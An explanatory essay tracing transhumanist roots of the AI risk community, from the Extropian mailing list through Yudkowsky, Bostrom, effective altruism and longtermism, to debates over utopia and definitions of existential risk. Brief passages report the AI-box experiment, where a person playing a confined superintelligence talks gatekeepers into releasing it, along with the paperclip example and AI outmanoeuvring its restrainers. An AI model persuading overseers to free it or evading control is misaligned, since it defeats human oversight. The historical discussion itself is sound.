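# Transhumanist and techno-utopian ideas in the AI risk community, and how they shape risk assessment

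## How worry about AI grew out of the transhumanist movement

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go far beyond the present limits of human lifespan, intellect and body. It became an organised movement in the 1980s and 1990s, and much of the early argument that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity came from its members. Most of those who made that argument wanted advanced AI, which they expected to end ageing and carry civilisation into space if things went well. Because they expected AI to be this powerful, some of them also asked what would happen if things went badly.

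Their successors belong to the AI risk community, a loose term for the researchers, funders, forum writers and laboratory staff who treat advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival or future. People disagree about how far the older hopes still shape this community's judgements. Someone who expects a vast and happy future may count different events as catastrophes, or weigh delay differently, than someone who mainly wants the present world to continue. Assessing claims about this influence requires some knowledge of who believed what, and when.

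Writers linked hope and fear about thinking machines before there was a transhumanist movement. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1959 that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", ending in either utopia or the extermination of the human race. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He asked whether anyone could prevent this and, if not, whether people could guide events so as to survive. Transhumanists adopted his term "the Singularity" for a coming period of technological change, driven by machine intelligence, so fast that it would transform human life.

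Not everyone who used the word focused on survival. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose books did most to popularise the idea, wrote an imaginary dialogue with a reader in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. When the reader asks whether we are risking the human race for the sake of what AI might give us, Kurzweil answers, "Yeah, basically."

### The Extropians

Transhumanists were meeting at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the 1980s. Late in that decade the British philosopher Max More created Extropianism, which the online chronology *Timeline of transhumanism* describes as a "hyper-optimistic philosophy" aimed at overcoming every limit, especially mortality. The name plays on "entropy", the tendency of things to decay. More's followers had an organisation, the Extropy Institute, and from 1991 an email list, which matters most for the history of AI risk.

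Several people who later shaped thinking about AI risk met on the Extropians' mailing list. Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA, joined when the list opened. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosophy student, joined in 1995. Other Extropians included Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist; Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology (the idea of machines that build things atom by atom); and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager. They discussed AI, nanotechnology, copying minds into computers, and cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them.

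In 1998 Hanson invited comments on Vinge's essay and continued the argument on the list. The exchange he preserved in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* is more sober than the movement's reputation suggests. Hal Finney doubted that economic growth would be the right measure of progress, because laboratories might produce ideas much faster than society could absorb them. He imagined a "social shear" in which some people pushed ahead while others hung back, and noted that shear strain often ends in catastrophe. Hanson pressed for clearer claims about timing. He has never accepted Yudkowsky's view that machine intelligence would take off suddenly, so the disagreement over how fast AI would advance is nearly as old as the community.

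### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, left school early and taught himself. He at first wanted superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task) as soon as possible, but later became the best-known advocate of stopping its development. Some of his early texts survive, and in 2008 he published a series of posts about his own mistakes.

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at nine. The book was a reply to writers who predicted famine and exhausted resources, and he came away believing that scientists and engineers had raised living standards against resistance from people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination. When somebody said that technology has risks as well as benefits, he suspected a bid for applause or a covert attempt at regulation. A couple of years later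 he discovered transhumanism through a popular book, then read a passage in which Vinge described how technological extrapolation breaks down once intelligence exceeds the human level. He decided on the spot to spend his life on this.

At seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page to the Extropians in a message titled *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. The page stated his first position as an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

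By 1997 he had an argument for it, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). We do not know whether life has meaning. Suppose there is some probability *p* that it has none and every outcome is worth zero. In an expected-utility calculation, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, that possibility adds *p* × 0 to the value of every action. It cannot change which action is best, so we may act as if life has a meaning. People have failed to agree on what the meaning is, so we should build a superintelligence to find out. If someone objected that the machine might kill everyone, his answer was that either killing everyone is in fact right, or nothing is right or wrong and the objection has no moral ground.

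The cancelling step is valid arithmetic, since outcomes of equal value cancel even if each is worth a hundred. The problem is the young Yudkowsky's assumption that whatever reasoning would compel any possible mind to act must be what humans mean by "right". Without that assumption, a machine could be extremely intelligent, discover every fact and still have no reason to care about people.

The first doubt concerned nanotechnology rather than AI. In 1997 or 1998 Yudkowsky argued with fellow technophiles who thought nanotechnology would be easy to defend against, some of whom spoke of impregnable diamond walls. He replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that attack had had the advantage over defence since 1945. During this debate he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at stake. Before then he had thought only of individual lives.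 He still wanted AI quickly, but now his reason was to have it before nanotechnology. He later gave this as an example of finding new reasons for an old conclusion.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) turned that reasoning into a strategy. He proposed an open-source AI industry leading to a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed us. He wanted the work finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005, which he called a deadline for getting there before nanotechnology, not a forecast. Supporters were to oppose attempts to regulate AI and evade any rules that passed.

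The same document defines success as the existence of at least one "transhuman" mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. It defines failure as any event that destroys all intelligent life in the solar system and so permanently rules out the Singularity. Yudkowsky added that most people would want to share the Singularity as widely as possible, so billions of deaths "would probably count as at least a partial failure". This account puts the loss of the future ahead of the deaths of people now alive.

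The plan also called for a nonprofit institute, and in July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins, who funded it, and Sabine Stoeckel. Later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it became the best-known organisation devoted to AI risk, but it began as a project to build AI. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, another online chronology, its stated mission from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

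The word "Friendly" in that mission reflects the second doubt, which Yudkowsky described in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008). In 2000 he still believed that if anything was right, building a superintelligence was, so nobody could justifiably object to the project. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them *even if life is meaningless*. Under his theory, respecting that preference would not be right either, because nothing is right in a meaningless world. But people with the preference would still have a motive to oppose his project and support a rival that respected their wish. This conflict of interest already existed, and it could obstruct his project even if life did have meaning. He also thought of Atkins, whose money he was spending and who would presumably prefer not to die.

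Yudkowsky thought this was a small problem that he could fix with a fallback morality, which a programmer could write into the machine in case pure logic supplied no motives. Once he tried to specify this morality in technical terms, he could no longer assume that a sufficiently clever machine would find goodness by itself. Over the following years, he concluded that a superintelligence would not be good by default, and that making it good was a difficult engineering problem that someone had to solve first.

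In these posts, Yudkowsky recounts his past to teach a lesson, and he warned readers that he did not trust his own reconstruction. The documents from 1996 and 1999 do support the main point, that he first wanted speed. It is harder to date when his views finished changing. He has asked readers to treat anything he wrote up to 2001 as the work of a different person, and called his writing from 2002 and 2003 doubtful.

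By March 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky was worried about containment. In an experiment that month, he played a superintelligence confined to a computer and tried to persuade a volunteer "gatekeeper", through typed conversation alone, to let it out. He succeeded, and succeeded again with a second volunteer that July. Much of this discussion took place on SL4, a mailing list he had set up for people already familiar with such ideas. The name is short for "shock level 4", the top of a scale he had devised for how much future technology a person could contemplate calmly.

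He stopped believing that intelligence leads to goodness, but he still hoped for the same future. The institute continued to hold that a friendly superintelligence would be an immense good.

### Bostrom's path from organiser to theorist

Bostrom never went through a reversal of this kind. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter on Bostrom's career, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) described a student who took degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience and spent his little spare time with other transhumanists. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, written to the Extropians in October 1997, Bostrom (1997) listed the transhumanist groups he knew of, in Sweden, the Netherlands and Boston, and said he would meet the philosopher David Pearce that Sunday to plan one for Britain.

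Their collaboration led to the World Transhumanist Association, founded in 1998 and now called Humanity+. Its founders wanted a form of transhumanism that universities could take seriously, which the Extropians' list had not usually offered. A group of activists wrote a founding declaration, and Bostrom wrote a long FAQ with help from more than fifty people. In *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) gave the one-sentence explanation he used in conversation, that people can and should use technology to escape the limits of their biology and "transform the human condition".

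By 2001 Bostrom was writing about "existential risks", meaning, roughly, threats of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. According to Ough, Bostrom feared that nanotechnology and machine intelligence might interfere with the species' ascent to a transhuman future. If that is right, the concept of existential risk included transhumanist hopes from the beginning. In 2003 Bostrom published the example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and converts first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

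In 2005 the entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom hired Sandberg as one of its first researchers. At first the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, including a European project on improving cognition, and Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a paper on the advances needed to emulate a whole brain in a computer. The institute was also interested in catastrophes. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer from a mailing list, entered academic publishing with a chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume that Bostrom co-edited and that also covered asteroids and nuclear war.

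In the early 2010s, as machine learning improved, the institute largely wound down its enhancement research. Bostrom was writing a book on catastrophic risks in general when the chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

### From mailing lists to laboratories

Yudkowsky meanwhile had trouble recruiting. He decided that people could not follow his advanced arguments without first learning how reasoning goes wrong, so between 2006 and 2009 he wrote almost daily about bias, probability and decision-making on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with Hanson. In February 2009 he founded the forum LessWrong, with those posts as its core. The movement that grew up around it is called rationalism. Its members try to reason and act better by studying probability and the known errors of human thinking, and many came to regard AI as the most important problem to reason about. The movement has little to do with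 the rationalism of Descartes.

Effective altruism had a different starting point. The movement tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then to do it. Ough traces it to Toby Ord, one of Bostrom's early hires, whom the philosopher Peter Singer had convinced that we owe help to distant strangers as much as to a child drowning in front of us. In 2009 Ord met Will MacAskill, then a graduate student, and the two set up Giving What We Can, whose members give away a tenth of their income. Their concern was poverty and neglected disease, which have little to do with transhumanism.

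The link was longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Ough credits it to the philosopher Derek Parfit (for a while Bostrom's and Sandberg's landlord), the economist John Broome and Bostrom himself. As effective altruists adopted it, they directed money and people to existential risk. Open Philanthropy, a funder inspired by the movement, made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI the next year. The history is stronger evidence that transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism shared people and money than that they are parts of a single ideology, as some critics argue.

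Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and reached readers that the mailing lists would not have. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it in public. Sam Altman, then running a start-up accelerator, called it the best thing he had seen on the risk from AI, and in 2015 he and Musk backed the founding of OpenAI. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, had a more direct connection to the movement. Its founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the annual conference of the Singularity Institute, and Thiel was also one of the institute's main donors. Dario and Daniela Amodei started Anthropic in 2021 with several others who had also recently left OpenAI. Two researchers, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, spent time at Bostrom's institute before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

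Transhumanist language faded from public view over these years. *Timeline of AI safety* describes close ties to transhumanism from 2000 to 2012 and a decade of "separation" afterwards, though these periods are the compilers' own judgement. The clearest sign of the change came in 2013, when the Singularity Institute became MIRI, having sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University. A new name is weak evidence that anyone's convictions had changed, and Bostrom still made transhumanist jokes, calling his institute's building "Corpsewatch Manor" when it moved to an office overlooking a graveyard. But some new recruits had never held transhumanist convictions, and some earlier writers had reached similar worries independently. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines pursuing badly chosen purposes. The American judge Richard Posner discussed the dangers of artificial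 general intelligence in 2004, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, after years of friction over hiring and administration. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By then Yudkowsky, who had once proposed to evade regulation, was asking governments to stop the technology altogether.

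### The field in late 2026

People who run AI companies have lately revived the old vocabulary. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Introducing the text in his newsletter, he wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). The lecture was mostly about sharing AI's benefits, and he promised to discuss the risks in later issues of the newsletter. A month later, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) collected views on the Singularity from six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers, including Altman and Kurzweil.

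*Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), Slashdot's digest of a Washington Post report, described how Dario Amodei leads Anthropic's staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that they jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". This evidence is second-hand and rather thin, but it suggests that a company known for its warnings also talks freely in-house about the future it wants.

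Effective altruism became a political target in the same months. The US Department of War posted that it was focused on "Americanism, not effective altruism". Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, replied that the movement consists of tens of thousands of people. Guided by evaluators such as GiveWell, he wrote, they have given $1.4 billion to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives. He added that The Economist's cover that October called effective altruism "this century's biggest idea". Singer helped to launch the movement he is defending, and his figures concern global health, so they are little evidence of what its members think of AI. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Puel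 (2026), in *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, introduced it to French readers as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution.

Many people who now work on AI risk have no transhumanist background. They came from machine learning, law, government or global health, often after 2015, and some have never read the Extropians or wanted to live forever. Their share of the field is a matter of impression, but nobody can infer a given engineer's hopes for the future from the field's origins. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) describes flying from a diplomatic posting in West Africa to effective altruism's 2017 conference in California, a few months after reading a book about the movement. She writes that many members, including some in AI safety, do not believe AI will kill us all.

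## The future that is hoped for, and the values behind it

The writers who came to AI risk through transhumanism wanted much more from the future than the present world with less illness and poverty, though someone can fear AI without wanting more than that. Several of them described at length the future they hoped for. They broadly agree that it would include an end to ageing, stronger minds and bodies, the option of living as software, wealth without labour, and the settlement of space. They agree much less on why these things are good or who should choose among them, so they would disagree about which outcomes count as losing the future.

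### What it contains

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) writes as a possible future person to the present human who might live to become that person. He calls for three changes. The first is to make life secure by attacking the causes of early death, then ageing itself, and in time by moving minds to "more durable media", with preservation in liquid nitrogen as a backup until then. He sees no natural end to this work, because he considers any death before the heat death of the universe premature if the life is good. The second is to expand people's general intelligence and special faculties such as music, humour and mathematics, and perhaps to add senses for kinds of value they now miss. The third is to raise well-being by removing the causes of suffering from the brain as well as by adding pleasure.

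Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" is rapturous in tone, but it includes warnings. Emotions have functions, so removing them carelessly could damage a mind, and Bostrom advises people to go easy on "paradise-engineering" until they have the wisdom to do it right. His narrator, a person from the future, fears that the pursuit of utopia will bring out the worst in people. But the letter also implies a reason to hurry, since the only guilt left in utopia is the knowledge that people could have created it sooner.

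Transhumanists use the term "uploading" for moving a mind to durable media. Technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Describing Anders Sandberg's interest in uploading, Ough writes that it might one day be humanity's best long-term solution to biological death. That depends on whether the model would be conscious and whether it would be the same person or only a copy. Transhumanists disagree about this. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, thinks no conventional digital computer can support a unified conscious mind, which would mean that people could not survive by being uploaded to one.

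In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He also expected tiny robots to repair the body from inside and intelligence to eventually spread through the matter of the universe. Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, is more cautious about dates and thinks on a longer timescale. *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, opens with the idea that human history may be just beginning, with enough time ahead to end disease, poverty and injustice for good.

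A talk from the same spring, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, gives the numbers behind that thought. Our species is about 200,000 years old, and a typical species lasts about a million. The horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another 450 million. If spacecraft could cross seven light-years at a time, and settlers set out again from each stop, they could reach almost every star in the galaxy. Some of those stars will burn for trillions of years. Ord gives an outer limit in *The Precipice*. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, nothing sent out today could ever reach a galaxy more than about 16 billion light-years away.

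Any humanitarian could share many of Ord's hopes. In *The Long Reflection*, an extract from the book, he looks forward to the end of persecution and of the harm people do to animals. But he also expects our descendants to find whole categories of value unknown to us, which he compares to "music we lack the ears to hear". Will MacAskill, Ord's co-founder, used the same phrase in a TED talk, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post that takes it as its title. Bostrom had used the image earlier, when his future person asked what harmonies people lack the ears to hear. This small piece of evidence suggests that the transhumanist picture of the future passed into longtermist writing along with the argument for protecting that future.

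*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) starts from material abundance. Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and use it sensibly, and that human labour then becomes obsolete. At "technological maturity", his term for a state in which productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum, human nature becomes "entirely malleable". Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a nearer future and focuses more on medicine.

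Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science journalist, attacks these hopes in *More Everything Forever* (2025), arguing that many of them are unlikely ever to be possible. He quotes Yudkowsky on the "glorious transhumanist future", a sign that the best-known advocate of stopping AI had not given up the old ambition. Becker's doubts about feasibility also matter for risk assessment, because AI cannot cause the loss of a future that was never possible. They don't settle whether such a future would be good.

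### The argument for life without limit

For Yudkowsky, transhumanism is what ordinary humane values become when people apply them consistently. He starts from cases on which nobody disagrees. It is good to pull an unconscious child off a railway line, and good to cure a 45-year-old of a disabling illness. The argument then runs as follows:

1. These acts are good because life and health are good, and death and sickness are bad.
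2. That reason makes no mention of age. If it stopped applying at some age, somebody would have to say which age and why.
3. Nobody has given a convincing answer.
4. So, if medicine could do it, saving a 95-year-old from death by old age would also be good, as would restoring an ailing 120-year-old to full health. The same holds for any lifespan, however long.

He extends the reasoning to intelligence. Suppose lead in the environment threatens to lower a boy's IQ from 120 to 110. Protecting him is plainly good. Now suppose his sister has an IQ of 110, and a treatment could gradually raise it to 120 without side effects. If an IQ of 120 is worth keeping, it seems worth acquiring. Bostrom and Ord stated this argument more carefully in 2006 as the "reversal test", which holds that anyone who thinks it bad both to raise and to lower a trait should explain why its present level is best.

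Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* likewise traces the movement to rational humanism, which relies on science and critical reason rather than revelation. Francis Bacon, one of the sources of rational humanism, wanted mastery over nature in order to improve human life.

The argument is strong against anyone who thinks death at 80 is good simply because it is usual. It is weaker against someone who thinks the value of further years fades gradually, because they don't have to name an exact age at which life stops being good. The argument also considers each person separately. Another century of life might be good for each person who gets it, but a society in which nobody dies would have very few children, and its rulers would never leave office.

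The argument's conclusion is only that a very long healthy life is desirable if it is possible. The four steps don't establish how much danger to accept in order to get it, or how soon. A person can agree with all of them and still want AI developers to stop, as Yudkowsky does.

### Kass and Sandel

Opponents of human enhancement, often called bioconservatives, deny that the familiar cases extend so easily. Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, argued in "L'Chaim and Its Limits" (2001) that much of what makes life good depends on mortality. In his view, people take their projects seriously because their time is short, can show courage because they have a life to risk, and make room for their children. He also thought that people who long for immortality want something else, such as wholeness or wisdom, which more years of the same life would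 not supply.

Part of Kass's argument is the psychological claim that short lives make people serious, and history gives some reason to doubt it. Ord notes that lifespans doubled worldwide over the industrial era. Few people believe that our ancestors loved more deeply because they died sooner. Even if short lives did make people serious, it would be a strange coincidence if the ideal length were the one medicine had reached by 2001. Kass's stronger point concerns the relation between generations. People who decline a treatment still have to live in a society that the treatment has changed.

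Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, made a different objection in *The Case against Perfection* (2007). The wish for mastery behind enhancement worried him more than its results. He argued that parents who design a child lose the ability to accept the child as a gift, and that a society that chooses its talents has less reason to share their rewards with the unlucky. Sandel did not object to healing, which restores a natural capacity, so he would protect the boy from lead but hesitate over his sister's treatment.

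Sandel's distinction supports a stronger objection to selecting children's abilities than to slowing ageing. A drug that slowed ageing would act largely by preventing cancer, heart failure and dementia, and treating those is healing by anyone's standard. A parent who selects a child's abilities, however, is choosing for someone who has no say, and arguing that intelligence is valuable does not answer that objection.

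### What people would do all day

Another objection is that a perfected life would be boring or pointless. Yudkowsky answered it with a series of posts on Fun Theory. LessWrong's reference entry *Fun theory* describes the aim as preserving curiosity and the love of learning even if greatly enhanced minds have exhausted all their original challenges.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *31 Laws of Fun*, condensed the series into advice for novelists and futurists. He told them to picture a typical day after people have got used to utopia, because streets of gold would please a tired peasant for only about two months. They should remove drudgery but keep difficulty. Boredom depends on how fast a mind generalises from its experience, so people who grow cleverer need new challenges sooner. People should therefore grow cleverer only as fast as they can absorb the change. They should do things with their own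 brains and bodies, or with tools they understand, and become more formidable over time. He came closer to Sandel's position in warning that altering minds is far more fraught than altering bodies or surroundings, and he advised would-be designers to try changing the environment first.

One of the laws, which applies directly to AI, is that humans should not have to share a playing field with vastly superior beings, because most people dislike being overshadowed. Yudkowsky's remedy is either to change people so that they no longer mind, or to keep the superior minds out of human affairs, perhaps by building powerful AI that is not conscious and does not interfere. He prefers stable rules that are the same for everyone to a guardian who arranges each life. By these standards, a rich, healthy and safe world run by benevolent machines could still be a disappointment.

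The central distinction in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is between two kinds of human redundancy, as the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains in his review. Under "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work, and Bostrom's answer is a culture of leisure that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Under "deep redundancy", machines do everything better than people, including the things people do for their own improvement. People would not need to exercise if tiny robots conditioned their bodies during sleep, or to study if an AI could edit knowledge into their brains.

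How much Bostrom can help people depends on what they require of a worthwhile life. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander goes through the possible requirements from least to most strict. For someone who wants to feel fulfilled, technology could produce that feeling directly, including the feeling that life has meaning. Someone who regards that as cheating could study great art with an enhanced ability to appreciate it. If they eventually tire of the art, simpler pleasures stay enjoyable, and Bostrom suggests that a cup of tea on one's 200th birthday may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. People who need a struggle could climb mountains under agreed rules, as climbers do now even though helicopters exist.

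People who want their efforts to matter are harder to satisfy. Bostrom suggests that a friend could bind herself to be sad unless you climb Everest, which would give you a reason to climb it. Alexander finds this gimmicky. For people who want a purpose that nobody created for them, Bostrom's book suggests religious ritual and honoring the wishes of the dead. If your grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, for example, a machine cannot do that for you.

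Bostrom also questions whether meaning requires making a difference. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life is directed towards the good and produces value. Hammerton explains that Bostrom concedes utopians would fail this test, but asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good, which they could do better than we can. Bostrom then builds a theory of meaning on which this can be enough. Hammerton thinks this shows that life in utopia could be meaningful on at least one plausible theory. But Bostrom neither defends the theory systematically against its rivals nor says how to weigh pleasure and beauty against a loss of meaning, so the claim that utopia compensates for the loss is unproven. Reviewers whom Robin Hanson quotes in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complain more bluntly that the book surveys possible answers and leaves the question open.

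Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. If science could predict exactly how much anyone with given genes and training would lift, a weightlifting contest would mostly show who had missed fewer training sessions, and in a world of artificial bodies the richest competitor would win. He prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls really dies. But a dying climber might shout that he regrets the choice and wants to be rescued. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* objects that Bostrom considers only humans, when the inhabitants of such a world might not be human, which leads to the dispute over replacement by AI.

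Deep redundancy is a weaker objection to long life than it looks. The problem comes from superintelligent machines leaving people with no work to do, which would trouble a 20-year-old too. A 300-year-old who still had work to do would not have this problem, so a person might consistently want unlimited lifespans and much less automation.

### Who decides what the future is for

The early transhumanists wrote mainly about what individuals might do with their own lives. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, an essay by Extropianism's founder, Max More, calls the outlook a "life philosophy" and places it beside secular humanism and Confucianism. Its political counterpart is morphological freedom, a term More introduced in the 1990s. Sandberg later developed it into a right to alter one's own body as one wishes, or leave it alone. On this view, a future in which the state improved everyone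 by force would be a failure, even if the citizens were happy. The principle offers less guidance on AI, because a company that builds a superintelligence changes everyone's situation, including that of people who wanted to be left alone.

Utilitarian versions judge the future by its total welfare instead. Pearce wants biotechnology to abolish involuntary suffering and replace it with gradients of bliss. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue that in many situations the most important feature of an act is its effect on the far future, because an enormous number of people could exist in the future and all the consequences of our actions matter, whenever they occur. This argument doesn't depend on enhancement or uploading, and the future people could be much like us. Transhumanist hopes increase the total welfare at stake, because they allow for more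 lives and better ones. Bostrom treats utilitarianism as one useful framework among several, although he is often taken for a strict utilitarian.

Other writers decline to say what the future should contain. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as the goal for a superintelligence. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would act where those wishes agreed, rather than on its builders' own values. Like his teenage plan to build a superintelligence and learn the meaning of life from it, the proposal leaves the machine to find the answer, but the machine must now derive it from human wishes. Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, or how much agreement it would find.

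MacAskill wants people to do the moral thinking themselves, in a "long reflection". *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects his early statements of the idea. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then put off irreversible choices, such as settling the stars in one particular way, while perhaps ten billion people spent ten thousand years or more debating what is valuable. MacAskill proposes this because people in the past were confident in moral views that were wrong. Aristotle, for example, thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. AI systems could supply arguments and even new moral experiences, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. He calls it reckless to tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it. If the debate never reached agreement, he suggests a compromise in which part of civilisation pursues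 art and ordinary flourishing and another part pursues pure bliss.

This openness has limits. MacAskill assumes greatly increased intelligence and technological power before the reflection begins, so some of the main decisions would already have gone against people who reject enhancement. Somebody would also have to spend thousands of years stopping impatient groups from launching their own colony ships. Lukas Gloor, whose objection MichaelA reprints, disputes the common inference that we should secure humanity's survival now and let wiser descendants settle the ethics. He argues that if careful and compassionate people end up in charge, most of the terrible futures have already been avoided. The danger, in his view, lies in futures where such people never gain control, which ensuring survival does little to prevent.

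MacAskill has since moved some way in the same direction. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post that launched his *Better Futures* essay series at Forethought, starts from the pessimistic premise that if humanity survives, its future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. *Better Futures* puts work on improving the future in "the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival.

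### The word "superhuman"

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, objects to how many of these writers measure minds. At a machine learning conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of losing control to "superhuman" systems, how a machine could deserve that word. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) writes that today's systems have no consciousness, feel no pain or love, and lack empathy and moral intelligence. She argues that calling a machine superhuman because it solves problems faster treats problem-solving as the measure of a person. She thinks enthusiasts and alarmists both encourage this habit, and that it leads people to undervalue their own agency.

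The best answer to Vallor is that Bengio uses "superhuman" to describe performance. A crane is superhumanly strong, and people don't feel diminished by it. Performance is what matters for control, because a system with no inner life could still outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it. AI has become far more capable since Vallor wrote, which strengthens this answer but doesn't affect her claims about consciousness. She accepts that unreliable AI in weapons and critical infrastructure is dangerous and needs better governance, but objects that the warnings don't need the word "superhuman".

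The answer covers the fears better than the hopes. When Bostrom imagines a being that reads all our libraries in the blink of an eye, and compares our best moments to the word "sun" written in yellow ink, he is ranking kinds of existence by more than performance. But the faculties he wants to enlarge include humour, nurturing and gossip, and Yudkowsky advises designers of utopia against offering artificially perfect partners, because dealing with other people is part of what makes human life rich. Neither man thinks of a person as a slow calculator. Vallor could still ask why a being should need to exceed the human to have these things, if they are the things worth having.

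## Counting lost potential as a catastrophe

If people could one day live as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine, a world that never gets there has lost something, even if nobody in it is harmed. Bostrom made this kind of loss part of the definition of existential risk, and most writers on AI risk have followed him. So when someone estimates the chance that AI causes an "existential catastrophe", their estimate depends partly on what they expect AI to do and partly on the future they hope for.

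### From posthumanity to potential

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. Among personal dangers, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. Among local ones, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

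Bostrom uses "terminal" for some harms that are not deadly. His examples for a single person include a life sentence in prison, because it radically reduces someone's potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. His definition applies the same idea to humanity. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, since a prisoner knows what he is missing, while a civilisation that stayed at its present level might not aspire to anything else.

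The paper divides existential risks into four classes. A "bang" is sudden extinction, accidental or deliberate, and a badly programmed superintelligence is one possible cause. Bostrom defined the other three classes by reference to posthumanity, the condition of beings who descend from humans or were made by them but differ too much to count as human in the ordinary sense. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives but covers only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses nearly everything we value. According to Bostrom's note in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, the paper grew out of a talk at a gathering of the institute, which was founded to promote nanotechnology. That audience probably found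 nothing odd in judging outcomes against posthumanity.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom gave the definition that people now quote most. An existential risk threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth too early or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also replaced the four classes:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
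- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, because civilisation collapses for good or levels off.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

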